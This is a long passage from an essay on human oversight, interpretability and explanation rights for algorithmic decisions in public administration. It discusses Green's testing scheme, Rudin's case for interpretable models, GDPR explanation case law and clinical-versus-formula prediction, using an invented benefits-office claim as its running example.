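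Oversight also affects who gets the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system matched him incorrectly. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bear more of the responsibility, since they chose to use such a system.

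In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the position of such officers a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest a system takes the blame for it despite not controlling it, which protects the system and those who built or bought it.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the August 2017 collision between the US Navy destroyer USS John McCain and another vessel, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let one helmsman take over the steering from another without realizing it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide,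 then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

### The proof that Green asks for

Green would neither abolish human oversight nor ban algorithms from government. For decisions with high stakes, an agency would have to do the following before it could use a system:

1. **Rule out forbidden uses.** Some uses would be unacceptable however accurate the system was. Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing, which many scholars and campaigners want banned.
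2. **Compare the decision with the system.** The agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs. It also establishes how far the system deserves trust, which requires rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and access to the code, the training data and the history of its development.
3. **Test people and system together.** Developers first watch laypeople use the system in a laboratory, which is quick and harmless, and then repeat the experiment with practitioners. The agency goes ahead only if the system improves people's decisions and they can do the checking expected of them.
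4. **Plan for monitoring.** The agency says how it will follow the use of the system after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.
5. **Seek approval.** The agency publishes its written justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body reviews it and can refuse.

The comparison in the second step gives four combinations:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
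|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | People decide, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy system** | The system decides, alone or for the most part | People decide, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit |

The income rule in the benefits office leaves little room for discretion, because the law defines earnings for a month. If the office corrected the rule and tested it properly, Green's scheme would let software apply it with hardly any human involvement. More human involvement could even make the decisions worse. As the rule stood, caseworkers should have decided the claims themselves.

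For the last step, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, city departments there have needed the council's approval to use surveillance technology, which the council can give only after a published report and a public meeting. American federal agencies already publish proposed regulations and respond to comments on them, and Green would extend this procedure to algorithms.

Much of this resembles the impact assessments that some laws already required when Green wrote. The new part was the test of people and system together, which none of the surveyed policies required. Green assumes that oversight does not work unless the agency proves otherwise.

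### What a reviewer is for

An agency can only test whether oversight works if it knows what the reviewer is supposed to achieve. Policymakers seldom specify this, according to Crootof and colleagues, who identify nine roles that a "human in the loop" may have. The person may correct errors, step in or shut everything down when the system fails, give reasons for the decision, or protect the dignity of the people it affects. The person may also bear liability, serve as proof that somebody did something, slow the process down, connect the system with its users, or be there because the law is meant to save their job.

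Each role needs a different test. A caseworker may do well at explaining a refusal to the claimant and listening to her reply without finding an error. Green's experiments would not measure that, nor would they settle the matter for American trade unions, which support human oversight requirements to protect jobs. An article from the Social Science Research Council describes a growing number of American bills with human-in-the-loop provisions for particular sectors, a trend that has continued into 2026.

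Crootof and colleagues also explain that a person and a machine working together can have the faults of both, because each changes how the other works. A slow reviewer holds up a fast system, a biased one makes consistent results inconsistent, and the system's speed and rigidity leave the reviewer little chance to consider the circumstances. Engineers have long drawn up lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", known as MABA-MABA lists, and a legislator who reads one may expect the combination to have the strengths of both. The benefits office instead ended up with a rigid rule and a caseworker who trusted the summary, and it took longer to issue the refusal than software alone would have.

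The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is an older example. The staff uncovered the reactor core by mistake, but an instrument had indicated that an open valve was closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Crootof and colleagues say the industry learned from the accident to look at how people and machines interact. They want lawmakers to do the same by regulating the whole system of people and machines, and take no position on which decisions should go to software.

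### A classification of set-ups

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe that interaction using an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In their description, the human is that source. The program, *T*, and the person's answers, *f*, together make up the whole decision process. A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. Pressing an emergency stop does not count as a result.

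This gives a way to tell set-ups apart:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks no real questions. The person can stop it or let it finish, but whatever it produces is the same whoever is watching.
- In an *endpoint action*, the program does its work, asks one real question and ends with the person's answer as the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In an *involved interaction*, the program asks several real questions, possibly without a limit fixed in advance, and computes further between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

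When a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers five routes, choosing one is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver and the planner would work out the destination, stops and route together.

The caseworker who could pay or refuse the claim had an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues think European law is mostly written for this arrangement and should encourage involved interaction. For example, the program might have prompted the caseworker to enter how often the employer paid its staff before comparing the two figures. Her answer would have prevented the false mismatch. But a designer would have had to think of the question, so even this set-up depends on work the office does before the first claim arrives.

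The classification covers what a reviewer can do, and a reviewer who approves everything may have the same powers as one who reads every file. Chiodo and colleagues describe the SCHUFA case as an endpoint action that slipped back into trivial monitoring. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell which set-up a real system has, since a program can prompt for input and then not use it.

They sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Only one group concerns the reviewer's own weaknesses. The groups come from earlier research and from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, so they do not show how often each kind of failure occurs.

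A fatal crash in March 2018 involved nearly all of them. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but nobody had programmed it to recognise a jaywalker, and for 4.1 seconds it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, about the time a person needs to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to do anything. She was partly to blame, but Chiodo and colleagues object that the law held her responsible and not the company.

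They also find a trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for it. Each real question reveals something about what the program is doing at that point, so a process with many questions is easier to explain. But the person's answers are then mixed with the program's calculations, which makes it harder to tell which caused a bad result. A single approval at the end makes the person's contribution obvious but leaves the earlier calculation hidden.

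Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, but their argument is informal, and good records could reduce the trade-off. An investigator with a full log could change one answer, run the program again and see whether the result changed. This would work less well if the new answer led to new questions, since nobody could know how the reviewer would have answered them. Clear responsibility, the other side of the trade-off, also has limited value. In the Uber crash, the person at the wheel was easy to identify, which helped make her the crumple zone.

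### The duty to inquire in British public law

British courts might achieve part of Green's aim without a new statute. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has contained the safeguards for automated decisions, but they do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty covers such decisions.

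The duty comes from a dispute about schools in Tameside, in the north-west of England. A newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the plan. When the House of Lords examined the order, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had considered the right question, which was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead with selection. He also asked whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer that question. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

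Both questions fit the kitchen assistant's case. The caseworker in effect asked whether the claim matched the tax record, but the law required her to ask what the claimant had earned for her work in May. She also lacked the payslips. Huq would also have the authority examine the system itself, how closely depending on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. Under this approach, the office would have needed some basis for believing its rule and score were suitable and reliable.

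Others have made similar points. *AI in local decision making*, an article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, connects the duty with councils that cannot explain where important data came from or how good it is. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) finds no adequate assessment of how two such tools affect the quality of decisions. Open Rights Group is a campaigning organisation, so the opinion presents one side's case.

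The duty is hard to enforce. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court explained that how much to inquire is mainly for the authority to decide. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the test can become more demanding without being changed, because the more an official relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about its reliability. This is a reasonable extension of the case law, but not yet settled law. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, thinks that judicial review, the procedure for such challenges, is not yet fully suited to scrutinising the official use of AI.

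A court would also act much later than Green's review body, only after the claimant had lost her money and sued. Nobody would have to run an experiment or ask the public, although an authority that expected a challenge would have good reason to test its system and keep the results. The duty would generally not apply to private companies such as banks.

### Who checks the institution

Under Green's scheme, the agency that wants a system also writes the case for it and organises the tests. The outside approval is therefore essential, but Green concedes that robust public participation in such decisions remains an open challenge. Elected politicians can also approve bad systems, as Australia's did with Robodebt. In Britain it is unclear who would do the checking, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. The committee also criticised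 how freely large technology companies can pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources. A small benefits office might have to prove that a system is fit for use when only the provider fully understands it.

Tests before launch can also miss problems that depend on time. In a February of 28 days, nobody on four-weekly pay has two paydays. If the office had tested its rule on that month's claims, it would have found no errors, and the first false refusals would have come in March. People's habits and skills change too. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores shifted over time, and Crootof and colleagues mention "skill fade", the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. A caseworker who has calculated earnings by hand for ten years may do very well in an experiment before launch, but that result may not hold for a successor who has only seen the summaries.

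Supporters of individual review argue that a system needs both proof of fitness and a human reviewer, since exceptional cases will arise even with a well-tested system. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is usually sensible, but a physician has to notice when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions.

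Michigan's experience supports both sides. Its unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those involving a reviewer. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so reviewers may account for only part of the gap. But even with reviewers, the error rate was too high for any agency that had tested the combination beforehand to justify using it.

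Green's scheme also keeps people in charge wherever a decision needs much discretion, so the disagreement is mainly about what an office may do while it has no evidence either way. Green would keep the software out of use until the tests are done. Under Article 22, the office could start straight away if a competent caseworker really reviewed each claim, but it would learn about the two paydays only if the caseworker noticed them or a claimant complained.

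## The view that the decision logic itself must be readable

A test on February's claims would have missed the problem of two paydays, but a payroll clerk who read the income rule could have noticed it in any month. People who want readable logic think high-stakes decisions should come from interpretable models, which a person can follow step by step. They don't accept the usual substitute, an explanation that a separate method or the system itself produces after the output.

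### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of Duke University made the best-known case for this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, the score in the Loomis case, seems to be a black box mainly because it is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company disclosed it.

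Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a caseworker who reads it cannot tell whether her case is in that 10 percent.

An explanation can also predict a model's results correctly while misdescribing how the model reached them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a simple model that imitates it using race could make almost the same predictions. A defendant might then read that he got a high score because he is black, although the original model never used his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula containing race to COMPAS scores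 and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her objection concerns only how COMPAS calculates its scores, and a score calculated without race can still affect racial groups very differently.

Opaque scores are also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to take that into account separately, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. Similarly, a caseworker who sees a score of 78 and hears that the claimant has just changed jobs can't tell whether the score already reflects the change.

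Long questionnaires also lead to typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of answers, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data from Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
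- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else the list predicts no arrest. On the Florida data it made both kinds of error, false alarms and missed arrests, about as often as COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

*share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

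where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of errors. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for Florida in under a minute.

The list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record. Many people would find that unacceptable. Because the list is so short, they can see the rule and object to it.

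Rudin conjectures that accurate simple models exist because a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. She proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. These accuracy figures would fit well into the written justification that Green wants from agencies.

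### Tables, points and logs

An office can make its decision frame visible with fairly old tools. A decision table lists every combination of conditions and the result for each. The income rule from the invented office would look like this:

| Record exceeds claim by more than 100 | Record exceeds 1,500 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No mark |
| No | Yes | No mark |
| Yes | No | "Mismatch" |
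| Yes | Yes | "Mismatch" and "over the limit" |

Whoever fills in the table has to think about the second row. Someone who states earnings of 1,450 but has a record of 1,540 is over the limit. The rule adds its note only to claims with a mismatch, so this claim passes unmarked. A programmer could easily overlook this case in the code.

The table is less helpful with the mistake about paydays, because it has no column for how often the employer pays, and a missing column is harder to notice than a wrong entry. Still, a reader who knows payroll could ask what "record" means and learn that the office counts money by the date of payment.

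A points system gives whole-number points for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. Doctors have devised hundreds of them by hand. In criminology they go back at least to Burgess's parole model of 1928, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Algorithms can now choose the points. Rudin shows one such five-item system for predicting reoffending. A total of −1 means an 11.9 percent risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means a 95.3 percent risk. A card like this shows the data, the weights and the threshold, and it should also show what quantity it estimates.

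An audit log covers what changes from case to case. For each claim it records the figures the system used and when it fetched them, the version of the rule, the result, the screen the caseworker saw, the options she had and what she did. An investigator could learn from it that the kitchen assistant's file began with "under-reported" and that the caseworker never opened the tax record. A log can do this for an opaque model too, but it will show only the model's inputs and outputs.

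### Finland's rules for automated decisions

Under a stricter version of this view in administrative law, a public authority may let software make decisions only if it follows rules that people wrote in advance. CORELS produces readable rules, but they would not qualify, because it finds them in past cases and no official has to have a legal reason for them.

Finland adopted something close to this view in 2023. According to Finnish Customs, new chapters in the Administrative Procedure Act and the Public Information Management Act took effect on 1 May, with a transition period until 31 October 2024. They give authorities the legal basis that Article 22 of the GDPR requires for automated decisions. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, described the bill as covering only fully automated, rule-based decisions.

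The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains how this Finnish authority applies the law. Software may decide a matter if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if a person has already dealt with the parts that do. An official decides everything else. The authority tells people when software has decided their case, and they can ask for an administrative review. The patent and registration office, PRH, always bases its rules on legislation or established practice, and it has published the decision that put its procedure into use.

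This puts human judgement at the stage where officials write the rules. The British regulator would not count that as human involvement. Finland relies instead on a law that authorises the decision, on publication and on review afterwards. Even the review may not involve a person. Hirvonen noted that the bill did not allow authorities to automate these reviews, but Customs has since begun to use automation for requests for review also, citing a provision of customs law.

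Finland is only a partial example of the view because its rules, as Hirvonen describes them, cover only decisions that software makes alone. They do not cover an official who consults an opaque score before signing. In the invented office, the rules would probably forbid automatic payment of claims whose learned score is below 70, but they would not stop the caseworker from reading the score of 78. The income rule might be allowed because people wrote it in advance, unless somebody noticed that it did not follow the law. Readable rules have done great damage in public offices, most famously in Robodebt.

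### A claim with seven points

Suppose the office replaces its score with a points card and checks every claim that gets 6 points or more. A warehouse worker has moved in with his sister after losing some of his shifts, and he reported the change late. He gets 7 points, so the office checks his claim.

| Feature | Points | Share of claimants with it | Average points | His points | Shapley value |
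|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late reporting | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 3 | +2.4 |
| Recent income change | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 2 | +1.4 |
| Shared address | 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| Past overpayment | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | 7 | +5.0 |

He can read the reasons off the card, but with an opaque model he would need an after-the-fact explanation. The card is also useful for seeing what the common explanation methods compute, because the correct explanation is already known.

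**Shapley values** divide the difference between a person's score and the average score among the features. The method starts with the average, 2.0, as the best guess about an unknown claimant. It then adds his features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the guess. Adding the fact that he reported late raises the expected points for that feature from 0.6 to 3, a change of 2.4. The size of a change can depend on the order in which features are added, so the method averages over all possible orders. The results always add up to the full difference, which is 5.0 here.

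The order in which the features are revealed does not affect the explanation of the score, because the card adds the points. It does affect the explanation of the check. If the four features occur independently, the office checks about 4 percent of claimants. Revealing the late report first raises the worker's chance of a check from 4 to 17 percent, but revealing it last raises the chance from 20 to 100 percent. Averaged over all 24 orders, late reporting contributes about 38 percentage points, the shared address 33, the income change 30 and the absence of a past overpayment −4. Late reporting contributes much more than any other feature to the score, but only slightly more to the check. Both explanations are correct, but an office that gives only one decides for the claimant whether to explain the score or the check.

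Shapley values are easy to misread. The income change has a value of 1.4, but without it the worker's score would fall by 2. The value also depends on the comparison group. Among seasonal workers, of whom perhaps 80 percent have had a recent income change, the same feature would contribute only 0.4. With an opaque model, the method also often combines features that never occur together, such as an age of 20 and 30 years of service, and the model's results for such people may mean little. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion with 30, so software usually estimates the values.

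**Local approximations** estimate how an opaque model behaves on cases similar to a given one. The method makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies most similar to the original more heavily. The formula is usually a weighted sum, and its weights serve as the explanation.

The worker's first three features can be present or absent in eight combinations. If he has no past overpayment, the office checks him only when all three are present. A weighted sum fitted equally to all eight combinations gives each feature a weight of 0.25. It predicts 0.5 for the worker himself, halfway between a check and no check, although the office certainly checks him. If the method uses only his own case and the three that differ from it by one feature, the formula fits perfectly and each weight is 1. The card and the claimant are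 the same, but the weights are four times as large because the neighbourhood is smaller, and whoever sets up the software chooses its size. Neither formula shows that late reporting carries more points than the other two features.

**Counterfactuals** name a change that would have led to a different result. A program finds one by altering the case until the model's output switches. On the card there are three that need only one change. Without the late report the worker would have had 4 points, and without either the income change or the shared address he would have had 5. So the office could truthfully tell him any of the following:

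- The office would not have checked you if you had reported on time.
- The office would not have checked you if your income had not changed.
- The office would not have checked you if you had not shared an address.

Someone has to choose which of these sentences to give him. The one about reporting puts the blame on him, and the one about the address might make him think he should move out. The one about income gives him nothing to act on, but it might lead him to complain that the office checks people because they have lost work. An office that wants few complaints has a reason to prefer the sentence about reporting.

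Rudin thinks the right counterfactual is the one that is easiest for the person concerned. One rejected borrower may find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and the lender seldom knows which. A person's circumstances can also change. If the check uncovers an overpayment, the worker will have 3 points for it from then on, so he could report on time next month, as the office advised, and still score 7.

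Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered case, which is a clear advantage over the other methods. But a counterfactual reveals very little of the rule. The worker could not learn from the sentence about late reporting that the office gives points for living with his sister. Language models can now also write fluent explanations of their own outputs, but fluency is no evidence that an explanation is accurate. It takes experiments to determine whether any of these explanations helps a caseworker notice a wrong recommendation.

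### How much accuracy readable models lose

Critics of Rudin most often reply that opaque models predict better. She disputes this for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or the number of late reports. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones.

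Later comparisons used a more flexible kind of readable model called an additive model, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the values from those curves. A points card is a very simple version. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven additive models against seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

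Opaque models have improved a great deal since then. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark for predictions from tables, and *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's leaderboard as of October 2026, which ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model that can also learn joint effects of two features, ranked 58th.

| Method | Kind of model | Elo rating | Improvability |
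|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Many decision trees added together | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Additive curves | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear | Weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

The last three rows are for versions that the testers tuned and combined. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains the two measures. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for each loss. By that formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71 percent of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98 percent. Improvability measures the margin of victory, which Elo ignores. For each dataset, testers calculate how much lower the best method's error was than the given method's, then average the results. If an EBM had an error of 20 percent, the best method's error would typically be about 16 percent.

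The EBM still does quite well against LightGBM, the sort of model Rudin had in mind, but it is far behind tabular foundation models. These learn from huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, and then make predictions directly from the past cases that a user supplies. The EBM was 277 Elo points behind the leader in June 2025 and 703 behind by October 2026, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because the field of competitors had changed. Rudin's claim that there is usually little difference between algorithms was reasonable in 2018, but it no longer holds as a general statement about tables.

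The gap in accuracy varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, with 1 as a perfect score. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.701 on one dataset, against 0.716 for a leading opaque method, but on another it scored 0.358 against 0.974. Heidemann, Hülter and Tekieli (2024) found a trade-off between accuracy and transparency when they predicted which employees would leave a German federal agency, although similar studies with simulated data had found none. An office also can't easily guess which readable model will suit it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions.

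The EBM's results may also make readable models look better than they are, because people can struggle to read an EBM. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) shows that an EBM's curves and contour maps can be too irregular for an expert to compare with what is known about the subject. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (John, 2025) adds that different sets of curves can describe the same predictions. For example, if two features nearly always occur together, a model can shift the effect from one to the other with hardly any change in its predictions, so a reader should not rely heavily on either curve.

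Koike's remedy allows only simple shapes, with at most 15 in the main test. On a diabetes dataset, this barely lowered the score, from 0.831 for the EBM to 0.824. For bicycle rentals, the typical error rose from 49 to 66. A points card is simpler still. It is a weighted sum with whole numbers, so the linear model in the leaderboard is a better guide to how it would perform than the EBM is. The best method's error was on average a third lower than the linear model's.

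Some researchers try to make the new models easier to inspect instead. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version that predicts from a weighted average of past cases and shows the weights. Across 55 datasets, this version was right 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for the best version of the original. A caseworker could see which earlier claimants the model treated as similar to the present one, but not why, because an opaque network works out the similarity.

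For the benefits office, the accuracy gap matters most in choosing which claims to check. A more accurate score would spare some honest claimants a check and let the same staff find more overpayments. An office that insists on a readable card should measure how much accuracy it loses on its own claims, as Rudin's weaker proposal would require. But a more accurate score would not have corrected the income rule that misread the kitchen assistant's pay.

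### Whether people would game a readable rule

If claimants know the rule, some may change their behaviour to avoid it. Rudin replies that a system people can game is probably badly designed. When a feature measures what matters, people can improve their score only by improving what it measures, which benefits everyone.

This is convincing for only some features on the card. A claimant who knows that late reporting counts 3 points against him may report on time, which is what the office wants. But one who knows about the shared address may leave his sister off the form. The office could look for features that are harder to hide, but in fraud control there may not be enough of them.

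Decision logic can be readable without being public. Caseworkers, auditors and courts can have the full scorecard, while claimants get the list of features without the points. The office could also check a few claims at random, so that a low score never guarantees that a claim will go unchecked. Withholding the points from claimants has a drawback, because they know things about their own lives that the auditors do not. The law also limits what the office can withhold from them.

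### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her showed very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the city of Vienna,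 which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation. An expert appointed by another court thought the woman should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of their data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company is not excused from explaining because its model is complicated. The explanation is meant to enable people to state their view and contest the decision.

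The words "actually applied" support Rudin's view, since an imitation of the model that relies on different features does not describe what the company did. But the judges did not require interpretable models. They suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to give the person a counterfactual, telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They did not discuss what a company should do when there are several counterfactuals, as in the warehouse worker's case.

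A company also cannot refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes the explanation would reveal one or expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

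The AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, its means of explaining its output. Article 86 lets people demand that the deployer clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies when a caseworker made the decision, where Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not help. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it.

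The EU has postponed Article 13 and other provisions to December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter but depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether claimants can rely on it before then. Neither article would require an explanation of a rule that officials wrote themselves, because the Act does not treat such a rule as AI.

The kitchen assistant would therefore have to rely on the GDPR and show that the decision to refuse her was in effect automated. How much she learned would then depend on the kind of explanation she received. The office could truthfully tell her that it would have paid if the tax record had shown 1,200, but she would have to guess where the other 1,000 came from. If the office told her that it counts all the money an employer pays in May as earnings for May, she would probably think immediately of her two paydays.

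## The view that reliable systems should decide, with a right to contest

The kitchen assistant could challenge the refusal once she knew how the office had counted her earnings. Some people think such a challenge is the best point for a human to get involved. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, they would let it decide routine cases, send doubtful ones to a reviewer, and give everyone a strong right to contest the result. They think having a caseworker check every claim wastes money and can add errors.

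### Formulas against experts

The main evidence for this view predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical formulas are better at predicting what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. About 20 studies had compared the two, and in all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

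In one of these studies, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The formula used only an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had these too, plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

Grove and Meehl also report on 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 showed little difference. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. The experts usually had more information than the formula, and their experience made little or no difference to the results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) also reports that the experts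 did relatively worse when they had interview data. This counts against the expectation that a conversation with the claimant will improve a prediction about her.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that formulas win almost by definition when people judge predictions by their average accuracy. Suppose 100 claimants have identical records and checks later find overpayments in 30 of them. A forecaster gives each claimant a probability *p* and receives a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if there was an overpayment and 0 if there wasn't. The average penalty is

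*0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²*

This is lowest when *p* equals the group's actual rate of 0.3, which gives 0.21. A *p* of 0.5 would give 0.25. A caseworker who sees only the same records can beat 0.21 only by luck. Nobody knows the rate in advance, so a formula uses the rate among past claimants, which works if new claimants are similar. Recht warns that such formulas often go out of date, and that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

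An expert can still beat a formula by using information that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such exceptions, but he wanted to count how often they were right when they claimed to have found one, and to ignore them if the formula still did better.

Recht stresses that Meehl's result covers only questions with a few possible answers and machine-readable data. It also concerns predictions, and although the benefits office's score is a prediction, its income rule is an interpretation of the law. No number of past cases can establish that pay received in May is pay for work done in May.

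More recent medical comparisons are less one-sided. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a review of 41 studies, found that clinicians were about as good as prediction models at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients, and sometimes better, although 39 of the studies had a high risk of bias. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* tested predictions of whether patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was correct in 67 percent of cases and clinicians in 63 percent, a difference too small to rule out chance. Grove and Meehl would still favour the formula in a tie, because it is usually cheaper.

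### Inconsistent judges

Part of the problem with experts is that they treat similar cases differently. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, cites studies in which asylum judges reached extremely different results even though cases were randomly assigned. Judges with more discretion also don't always consider more of the facts. In a British experiment on bail, a rule using only two factors best described how about three quarters of the participants decided.

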